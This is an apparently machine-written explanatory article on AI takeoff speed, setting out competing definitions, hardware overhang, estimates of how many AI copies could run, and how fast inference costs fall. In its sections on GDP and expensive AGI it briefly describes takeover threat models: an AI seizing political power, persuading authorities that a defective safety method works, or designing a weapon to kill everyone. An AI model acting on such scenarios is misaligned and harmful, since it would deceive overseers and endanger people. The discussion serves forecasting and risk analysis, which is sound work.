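# Takeoff speed and the cost of hardware when powerful AI is first built

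## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from one stated level of ability or impact to another, for example from matching human professionals to far exceeding them. The term is used in debates about the risks of advanced AI, where speed matters because it determines how long people have to notice what is happening and respond. Both levels need to be named, because two forecasters who expect the same events can still disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" if they measure from different starting points.

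Hardware matters when the first powerful AI system is finished because it limits how many copies can run. Imagine that a company builds a program that does the work of a good engineer, and its data centres can perform 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second. If one copy needs 10²⁰ operations per second to work at a human pace, the company can run ten copies, which is a small team. If one copy needs only 10¹⁴, it can run ten million, which is more engineers than all but the largest countries have. The program is equally capable in both cases, but the world is likely to change more in the following months if each copy needs less computation.

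### Compute

Compute means computing work or the capacity to do it. Researchers measure the work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and the capacity in FLOP per second. Developers use training compute once, to create a model. The model uses running compute, which many authors call inference compute, every time it works. Whether AI can do the work of ten engineers or ten million depends on running compute.

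AI progress depends on algorithms as well as chips, because better algorithms get more out of the same chip. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, combines the two into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. In the report's illustration, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, a gain of one order of magnitude from software alone.

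The multiplication can make a great difference, because counting only chips can miss most of the growth. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that raw compute capacity for AI in the United States grew by over 200% a year in 2024 and 2025, more than tripling each year. Its estimate for the growth of quality-adjusted AI output is over 2,000% a year, or more than twentyfold. The second figure is less certain, since it depends on how fast the price of a fixed level of performance fell and on an estimate of algorithmic progress.

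### Three measures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Human-level machine intelligence is roughly what this field now calls AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of those tasks. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom calls the takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These categories don't cover a takeoff that takes a few weeks. The ranges correspond to how people could respond. For example, a legislature would have time to pass laws during a takeoff lasting decades, but not during one lasting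 hours.

Bostrom also offered a formula for the pace:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom defined the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. He called the point after which the system contributes most of that effort itself the "crossover". He expected effort to rise once AI reached human level and recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, so he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likelier than a slow one. The formula is true by definition, so his conclusion depends on those two expectations, and the chapter summary calls the case for them weak.

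This measure is hard to apply because its start and end points are poorly defined. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes both "AGI" and "superintelligence" as very slippery terms, because it is hard to state how "super" an intelligence is without naming feats it could achieve. The essay adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a mild version of AGI in mind. They therefore also report a long wait between AGI and superintelligence, so their takeoff looks slow partly because they start measuring it earlier.

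In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic output rather than intelligence. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. The test also works on other timescales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

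Christiano asked whether the world would pass through a stage when growth was already extraordinary but not yet explosive. He expected that it would, because somewhat weaker systems should come first and already matter a great deal. In the fast scenario, as he put it in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%/year". His test has a yes-or-no answer and does not measure duration.

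It can also fail to give either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding proponent of fast takeoff, replied that he mainly expects growth to stay around 5% until an AI kills everyone, without ever reaching 3,000%. He would call that a fast takeoff on Christiano's terms only if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a doubling of world output.

Davidson measures takeoff speed by the time it takes AI to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their work, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, even if none has yet done it. Davidson roughly estimates that AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output at the 20% point, because the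 world economy is worth about $100 trillion, about half of that pays for human labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.

He concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as automated driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck on the same framework, partly avoids the problem by counting backwards from full automation and giving the doubling time of world output at each point. Other weaknesses are harder to avoid. It is difficult to measure what share of tasks AI can do, and the list of tasks in an economy keeps changing.

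Davidson's definition ties takeoff speed directly to the cost of hardware. AI can "readily automate" a task only if it is capable of the task *and* there is enough compute to run it in place of every person now doing that task. He defines AGI by capability alone, so a laboratory could have AGI while the world was still years from full automation, if each copy took up a large share of the available chips. Bostrom's measure would not capture that wait, except through any effect the chip shortage had on the next round of research.

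### Speed, continuity and date

The word "slow" is confusing in this debate. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* says its author had long assumed that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time, whereas many people use the phrase for a smooth one. Speed and smoothness are separate properties. A system whose ability doubles every week improves a thousandfold in ten weeks without any sudden jump. Conversely, a breakthrough could produce a large overnight jump followed by thirty years of small refinements. Davidson's simulations contain no sudden jumps but still give a median takeoff of about three years.

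A third quantity is the date at which takeoff begins, usually discussed under the name "timelines". For a given difficulty of building AGI, a more gradual takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, which is the opposite of most people's first guess. Suppose AGI requires twenty years of research at the pace of unaided humans. If AI is useless to researchers until the end, AGI arrives in year 20. If weaker systems become useful halfway through and double the pace from then on, the remaining ten years of work take five, and AGI arrives in year 15.

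Christiano drew on this when he wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, earlier. Yudkowsky thought the phrasing misleading because people who believe in gradual takeoff usually also believe that superintelligence is harder to reach. In his drawing, the "slow" curve starts to rise a little before the "fast" one peaks, and reaches the same height later. The two points are compatible, since Christiano holds difficulty fixed and Yudkowsky is describing what people on each side tend to believe.

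### Ability and impact

Definitions of takeoff speed also differ in what they measure. The slide deck distinguishes how fast AI improves around human level from how fast its effect on the world grows. Bostrom measures ability, while Christiano measures impact. Davidson measures something in between, the effect AI could have on the economy if firms adopted it wherever it was profitable.

Planned Obsolescence also proposes measuring AI's impact by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many "years of progress", at the average pace of the past twenty years, each calendar year would bring if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. On a fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly moves, then delivers centuries of progress in months, weeks or days.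 On a slow view, AI can speed up its own improvement dramatically only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on, so the acceleration is gentler, though it still produces an unrecognisable world within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, because they think automated science will make research only modestly faster or merely keep it from stagnating. Someone can hold this view and still expect AGI in two years.

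### One trajectory scored three ways

A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. At the start of year 0, AI can readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. At the start of year 8, a company finishes the first AGI, but it needs so much compute that the world's chips can run only a hundred thousand copies. Six months later, the company has a superintelligent successor, which is just as scarce. Versions that need less compute and new data centres follow, and by the start of year 10 there is enough compute to run AI that does all the cognitive work people do. Meanwhile, regulation and slow adoption hold the economy back. World output grows by 3% a year through year 5, then by 5%, 7%, 10% and 14% in years 6 to 9, and by 120% in year 10.

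| Measure | What it compares | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | First AGI to superintelligence | Six months | Moderate |
| Christiano | Growth over the four years before output first doubles in one | 41%, well short of a doubling | Fast |
| Davidson | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Ten years | Slow, against his median of about three |

If the technology stays the same but firms adopt it more eagerly, so that output grows by 15%, 18%, 22% and 28% in years 6 to 9, output more than doubles over those four years. Christiano's test now gives "slow", although the AI is the same and changes the world sooner than in the first history. This result fits his purpose, which was to ask whether enormous change would arrive before explosive change, as it does in this second history. But a reader who sees only the word "slow" will probably think that AI changed the world later.

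### The test applied to history

An advantage of Christiano's test is that it can be applied to the past. AI Impacts, a research group, did this in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) to find out whether a fast takeoff in his sense would be unprecedented. For each date in Wikipedia's table of gross world product estimates, the group worked out how long the latest doubling had taken and looked for an earlier doubling that had taken no more than four times as long.

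Two cases failed the test and so count as fast. World output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of agriculture, apparently without any earlier doubling in twenty-four thousand years or less. The three centuries after 1300 came close to counting as fast, but an earlier doubling rules them out. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been recovery.

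The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so by this standard the largest economic change of the last few centuries was a slow takeoff. The most recent fast takeoffs happened in prehistory or around its end.

This evidence may be weak, because the two exceptions fall where the data are poorest. For the older one, AI Impacts had to extrapolate a doubling time of about 45,000 years from the 15,000 years output had taken to grow by $0.6 billion, a third of the $1.8 billion needed to double. In an online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel objected more generally that ten thousand years of economic history look too complex and varied for a simple model with stable parameters to capture. David Roodman, who has built such a model, defended the value of these outside views. The AI Impacts check does not require a growth model, but its estimates for early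 dates must be roughly right. It suggests that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be rare but perhaps not unprecedented.

### The dispute over GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of that check, has also argued that the important thing to watch is the "point of no return", the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, rather than world output. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and any acceleration of growth, but the two may result from different advances or follow them after different delays. Speeding up the whole economy requires firms to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Seizing political power, or merely persuading the authorities that a defective safety method works, might take much less time. The point of no return could therefore come years before growth accelerates, though Kokotajlo grants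 that it could also come years after.

Kokotajlo offered European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to follow its old trend, and its growth accelerated only around 1850. A fairly strong reply is that world averages obscure what was happening in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by the standards of antiquity, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. On those figures, an observer watching Britain would have seen the acceleration well before 1850. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

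The two sides did not converge on the main point. Christiano continued to expect growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products should have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy each generation in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Yudkowsky expects adoption to be slow, noting that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time goes to bureaucracy. He expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly.

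GDP is also an awkward measure of takeoff speed. Statisticians value output at recent prices, so whatever AI makes abundant becomes cheap and soon counts for little. And if AI only replaces workers, the result of Christiano's test depends on how fast AI's own output grows. If human output is held at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the dividing line, and takeoff is fast if AI output grows much faster than that. If people and AI work better together than apart, AI adds to output earlier, which makes a slow takeoff more likely.

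Current data fall on both sides of that line, depending on what one counts. Korinek and McKelvey find that American spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year, a factor of about 2.4, while quality-adjusted output grew more than twentyfold. Neither figure measures AI's contribution to world output, so neither settles the question, but the gap between them suggests that much could depend on the choice of measure.

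The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of explosive growth and, as of June 2026, reported no decisive evidence of takeoff. The lab chose direct measures of economic effect over more speculative early signs. Its result is good evidence that the economy has not taken off, but much weaker evidence about what AI systems can do. If Kokotajlo's argument is right, the indicators would look the same shortly before a point of no return.

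Kokotajlo proposes replacing GDP with a different test, calling a takeoff slow to the extent that there are small failures to learn from before any catastrophe, people are widely alarmed, several different projects and kinds of AI share the lead, and the world has already become strange. These conditions are closer than GDP to what people worry about. But he admits they lack precise criteria, and nobody could have checked them against ten thousand years of data.

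In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a government requisitions the country's largest computing centres and uses them to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 to run for each hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, which counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. In the story, the point of no return has passed long before then. Hardly any employer would use the AI when the same $10,000 would buy a hundred hours from a professional who charges $100 an hour, but a political faction with the right problem might need only one copy.

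## How the cost of running the first system limits the number of copies

In Kokotajlo's example the AI stays rare because each hour of its thinking costs so much. If an equally capable system needed little hardware, millions of copies could be running within days. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes both possibilities. A hardware overhang exists if there is already enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software for them. People can divert that hardware to the new software, so as soon as one powerful system exists, a large number probably do. If the software arrives before the hardware to run it has become cheap, the first powerful system is very expensive and stays rare.

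Hardware can count as an overhang even when it is in use. AI chips are too expensive to leave unused for long, but a company that is using its chips to run a weak model for customers can load a stronger model onto them as soon as it has one.

### Early software and late software

The idea predates today's methods of building AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from a popular argument that cheap computers would soon match the human brain, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. They considered what would happen if software, rather than hardware, turned out to be the obstacle. ("Singularity" was then a common name for runaway growth of machine intelligence.)

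Anders Sandberg's short summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), sets out the reasoning. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. It will run on something like the largest supercomputer of its day, with little computing power left over for more copies, and later progress can go only about as fast as hardware grows. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving for years after it has passed the level that an AI needs. When somebody finds the right algorithms, there is already enough hardware to run many copies, or faster or larger versions.

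Suppose that one human-level AI would need a $1 billion computer in 2030, and that the price of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, a billion dollars buys enough hardware to run one copy. If the software takes until 2050, the price will have halved ten times, and a billion dollars will buy enough to run about a thousand copies.

Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be gradual and a late one sharp, and that a late but smooth takeoff was hard to argue for coherently. He suspected that software was the real obstacle. Since 1970, computers had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

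His conclusion depends on hardware continuing to get cheaper during the wait. If prices in the example stopped falling in 2034, a billion dollars would buy only four copies in 2050, and a takeoff could be both late and smooth. The argument also assumes that the same machine creates the AI and runs it. That was a natural assumption in 2010, but it describes current AI poorly, as the arithmetic of training shows further on.

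The idea reached a wider audience in 2014, when Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called it a "computing overhang" and suggested that AIs copied across cheap hardware could quickly outnumber people. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom noted that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another of the reading group's chapter summaries, he thought faster hardware progress would probably leave a larger overhang and so less time to respond. He also expected it to help small projects compete, and thought they were less likely to care about safety.

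Readers of the book raised a good objection in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*. If hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly make up for bad software, developers should already be using a lot of it before their AI reaches human level. One participant answered that AI might suddenly become able to use the extra hardware, but admitted that this sudden change would need an explanation.

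The objection is strong against an overhang of unused chips, but much less so against chips already running weaker AI, because the better that AI is, the more chips its owners will have bought to run it.

### Counting the workers

The number of copies follows from a division:

copies = running compute available / running compute per worker

Both quantities can be measured in tokens, the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. One is the number of tokens a company's chips can generate in a day, and the other is the number an AI generates while doing what a person does in a working day.

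Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this method to estimate how large an AI research workforce one company could run. The paper's many authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics. They put OpenAI's capacity at around 10¹³ tokens a day. For the other quantity they turn to a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is

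10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or about 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in the tokens per researcher-day in each direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies each employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate of 20 million AI researchers assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. Whether the first such AI will be that cheap is the main uncertainty, and the tenfold range doesn't cover it.

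Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), so the two estimates aren't independent. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, went into more detail. It estimated the tokens in two ways:

- **From the chips.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) for running models, enough for some 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
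- **From usage.** ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other companies' use of the model, that is 20 trillion tokens a day.

The agreement is reassuring, but the chip estimate is so imprecise that the two estimates were unlikely to disagree. Epoch settled on a median of 19 trillion.

The number of tokens needed to match one worker is much harder to estimate. Epoch estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as one of GPT-5's, so Epoch also looked at software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million per working day, which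 gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the approaches, Epoch arrived at 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Chan and colleagues get a figure about three times higher from about half as many tokens, because they assume that a day's work takes fewer of them. Both ranges are wide, so the difference doesn't mean much. Both estimates are based on how many tokens a model uses on well-defined software and research tasks, so if real research needs ten times as many tokens for a day's progress, both are ten times too high.

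An older method divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Epoch's 10²⁵ FLOP a day could run about 100,000 workers, seventy times fewer than 7 million. (Epoch says 500 times, which doesn't fit its own figures.) Nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of a thousand, so the token method is probably better for work that AI can already do, but it can't be used for work AI can't yet do because there are no tokens to count.

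### What "worker" leaves out

In these estimates, a digital worker is a unit of output equal to one human working day per calendar day. A copy that runs around the clock at human speed supplies three working days in each calendar day, so Epoch's 7 million workers might be 2.3 million copies. If each copy also thought a hundred times faster than a person, they might be only 23,000 copies.

For some purposes, the few fast copies would be much more useful than many slow ones. As Sandberg pointed out, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten years on the same problem, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Running copies a hundred times faster shortens every step that consists only of thinking, whereas running a hundred times as many may leave most of them waiting. Forecasters therefore sometimes give both the number of copies and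 their speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for example, considers a starting workforce of 30,000 expert-level AIs that each think at 30 times human speed. A fast copy loses much of its advantage when it has to wait for a laboratory test or a slow piece of software, which nobody can speed up in the same way.

The estimates also leave out quality. Epoch's 7 million workers can do only what GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI couldn't replace 7 million employees with them. Chan and colleagues note that a genius might do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. In that case, 20 million copies of an average researcher could be worth less than a few thousand copies of an outstanding one, and a developer might do better to use the same compute for fewer, more capable workers.

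Finally, OpenAI uses, or could use, the capacity in both estimates to serve its customers, so using all 7 million copies for research would leave no capacity for customers. If it put half of that capacity into research, it would have half as many researchers and would still have to turn away a great deal of business. A company might accept that if it expected its AI to produce a decisive technical lead, but might not if it needed the revenue to pay for its chips.

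### If the first system is far more expensive

The formula shows how much the first system would have to cost to run for copies of it to stay rare. The table uses Chan and colleagues' estimate and changes only the compute per worker.

| Running cost per worker | Workers | Range | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million | The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff |
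| 1,000 times as much | 20,000 | 2,000 to 200,000 | The leading AI companies together have about 10,000 employees |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 20 | 2 to 200 | A small research group |

If AI cost a thousand times more to run than it does today, it would be scarce in the economy as a whole but could still be plentiful in AI research, provided that its owner thought research the best use of it. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 for a task that takes a software engineer an hour, for which the engineer might earn $50 to $100. At a thousand times the price, the same task would cost $1,000 to $10,000, and the top of that range is the price in Kokotajlo's example. There would still be 20,000 AI workers, twice as many as the number of people all the leading AI companies employ. For the AI workforce to shrink to the size of a 2,000-person research staff, the cost per worker would have to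 be about 10,000 times today's.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make one of the most detailed cases that AGI could stay expensive. They give only a 16% chance that running it will cost less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work by 2043, even if researchers have by then invented the algorithms and found a way for AI to learn faster than people do. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and that AGI might need up to four orders of magnitude more or fewer. They also estimate that the computers of 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and they expect no more than two orders of improvement within fifteen years because chips are running into the physical limits of transistors.

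Another estimate of the computation the brain performs is at least 100,000 times the one that Epoch used. The chips that OpenAI had for running models in 2025 could support about a hundred thousand human-level workers on Epoch's estimate, but only about one, or a tenth of one, on the higher estimate.

Later evidence has weakened Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's case. In 2025 GPT-5 could already do some hour-long programming tasks for well under $25, and Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. The brain's computation was evidently a poor guide to the cost of this kind of work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that they were talking about nearly all valuable work, and that the tasks AI still can't do may need as much computation as the brain uses. That is possible, but it becomes less likely with each new kind of work that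 AI learns to do cheaply.

### Why training leaves hardware behind

A developer who has just trained a model also has the chips that trained it. Training the largest models can take three months or more, and during that time the chips can't do much else. Once training ends, the developer can use them to run the model.

Two standard approximations show how much work they could do. Let N be the number of parameters in the model, which are the numerical settings that training adjusts, and let D be the number of tokens in the training data. Then

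training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

running compute per token ≈ 2 × N

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more operations. The compute that trained a model on D tokens can therefore generate about 3D tokens with it.

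Suppose a developer trains a model on 10¹³ tokens over 90 days, then runs it on the same chips for the next 90. The chips can generate 3 × 10¹³ tokens in that time, or about 3.3 × 10¹¹ a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 5 × 10⁵ tokens, this is equivalent to about 670,000 researchers working for three months.

The number of copies of a model that can run on the hardware used to train it doesn't depend on N, the model's size. A model ten times larger takes ten times more compute to run, but it also takes ten times more to train, so its developer must have had ten times as much hardware.

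If a developer spends all its money on the chips for a large training run, it will then have enough hardware to run hundreds of thousands of AI workers. Human-level AI can therefore arrive with a hardware overhang even if researchers build it as soon as they can afford to. This undermines the part of Sandberg's argument that predicts a gentler takeoff, because he expected that AI built this early would leave almost no hardware for further copies.

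Other estimates made in the same way are larger. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* calculates that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times as much work as in the example above, because the framework behind the calculation assumes that training takes far more computing power relative to running. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. As chief executive of Anthropic, he has seen real training clusters, but he also has an interest in people believing that his products will be powerful.

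The true number could be well below 670,000 for several reasons:

- **Long reasoning.** Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. With Epoch's figure of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, the 670,000 researchers become 42,000 to 420,000.
- **Inefficient use of chips.** In training, a chip can process many tokens of a text at once. When a model writes, it has to produce them one after another, and the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Epoch assumes that models use only 5% to 30% of the chips' theoretical capacity when they run. If training used 40% and running used 10%, the 670,000 would become about 170,000.
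- **The next model.** The developer will probably want the chips for experiments and for training a successor, so they may be free for only a short time.

Other factors increase the number of copies. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, which adds to training compute and so to the hardware available afterwards. They can run a finished model with less precise arithmetic than they used to train it. They can also train a smaller model on more data. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens keeps training compute the same but lets the chips run twice as many copies, or 1.3 million in the example. A company that already has customers also owns many chips besides the ones used for the training run. Epoch estimated that 44% of OpenAI's computing hardware was running models in 2025. If OpenAI had used all its hardware to run models, the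 7 million workers would have become about 16 million.

Long reasoning can change the number of copies far more than the other factors can, because it has no fixed limit. A developer can let a model think for longer, or have it attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. If this improves the answers enough, the first system to reach AGI may do so only at settings that are very expensive to run. With a thousand times as many tokens per working day, the chips from the training run would support 670 researchers, and with a million times as many, they wouldn't support even one. For current kinds of AI, this is the most plausible way for the first AGI to be rare. Researchers may then be able to make it less rare without building new chips, by finding ways to reduce how much the model has to think.

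### Whether expensive means slow

Some people concerned about AI risk have inferred that takeoff will be slow if the first AGI is expensive to run. They reasoned that as long as the smartest AI needs a large share of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of fast-thinking copies.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a bad argument. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that needed a significant fraction of the world's computing power might be smart enough to discover new algorithms and chip designs. These might soon lead to a thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster. They add that if building AI takes more computing power than running it, plenty of hardware will be available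 to run it after training, as in the calculation above.

To show how much room there is for improvement, they compare a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a human body, which uses about 100 watts. An AGI that needed a one-gigawatt data centre to itself would use as much power as ten million people. Evolution has shown that intelligence can run on far less. The comparison has less force if AGI is cheap to run from the start. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 480,000 of them draw around 340 megawatts, or roughly 50 watts for each of Epoch's 7 million workers. But the inference that high running costs would make takeoff slow only concerns an AI that starts out expensive to run, and such an AI would have a great deal of waste to remove.

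The best reply is that putting a cheaper design into use takes time, because it requires steps that intelligence can't simply skip. Chan and colleagues describe several of these steps. New chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, so better chip designs wouldn't help much in the first months. Researchers usually have to test a new algorithm in experiments that themselves use compute. If a single copy of the AGI occupies a large share of the chips, its owner has to choose between using them to run the AGI and using them to test its ideas. And if the improvement requires a new model, training it can take months.

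The reply is much stronger against new chips than against new algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better software could make AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware, with no wait for factories. Some software improvements also avoid a full training run, such as improving an existing model after its main training or finding a more efficient way to run it. Chan and colleagues mention such shortcuts but say it is unclear how far they can go.

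Suppose the first AGI costs a million times more to run than today's systems, so the company that owns it has 20 digital researchers. To get to 20 million, the company has to cut the cost tenfold six times. If each cut needs a three-month training run and little else, this takes eighteen months. If each needs a year of experiments, it takes six years. If the AGI finds ways to shorten its reasoning without training a new model, each cut might take a few weeks, and there would be millions of copies within a year. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the last case, but they don't estimate how long each step would take.

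The start of this process is the hardest part to predict. Twenty AI copies with the ability of ordinary researchers would add 1% to a human staff of 2,000, and the company would make its first cut in costs hardly any sooner than without them. If the twenty were much better than any human researcher, they might find in a week what the other 2,000 had missed for years. Yudkowsky and Soares have this more capable system in mind, and they think intelligence probably has thresholds beyond which a small increase makes a great difference. So the disagreement is partly about how capable the first expensive system would be.

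If the first powerful AI is expensive to run, a slow takeoff is more likely but not guaranteed. People would have at least as long as the first few cost reductions take, which may be months or years. But the high cost wouldn't protect them from a dangerous task that an AI needs to do only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who are confident that cheap AGI is a long way off, exclude such tasks from their forecast for this reason. They note that if an AI could design a weapon capable of killing everyone, the AI's hourly price would be irrelevant.

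## How fast an expensive AI capability becomes cheap

Most employers will not use a powerful AI until running it costs no more than paying a person. If its price falls by the same factor every year, a short formula gives the length of the wait:

years to parity = log(starting cost / human cost) / log(yearly price fall)

The yearly price fall is given as a factor, so 5 means next year's price is a fifth of this year's. For Kokotajlo's $10,000-an-hour AI to cost the same as a $100-an-hour professional, its price has to fall 100-fold. The table shows the wait for this and other starting costs.

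| Starting cost, compared with a person | Price falls 5-fold a year | 13-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 3.6 | 2.4 |

If costs fall fivefold each year, an AI that starts out ten times more expensive takes only 1.4 years longer to reach cost parity with human workers. Highly paid work reaches parity earlier for the same reason. The $10,000 AI would undercut a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour 1.4 years before it undercut the $100 professional. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers does not include any wait for costs to fall.

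The formula applies to one fixed level of ability. By the time the first AGI is as cheap as a human worker, its developer will probably have a better system that is expensive to run. The best AI could therefore always be scarce, even if each level of ability is scarce for only a few years.

### How fast prices have fallen

The most recent estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese press account, describes the method. Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), with two in mathematics, one in science and two in game puzzles. For each score on each benchmark,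 they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting all the tokens the model used. Costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year, and by 39% to 43% a quarter in the games, or 7- to 9-fold a year. By comparison, the price of computing fell about 1.5-fold a year between 1940 and 2001.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which Ben Cottier and three colleagues published in 2025, gave a much wider range. They measured how fast the price of reaching particular milestones on six benchmarks had fallen. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the prices for the other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were all from the latest year, so they were the least certain to last. These were prices per token, which can mislead when newer models write much longer answers. Epoch AI's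 *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a footnote and adds that the older analysis was probably unusually vulnerable to models having been trained towards the tests.

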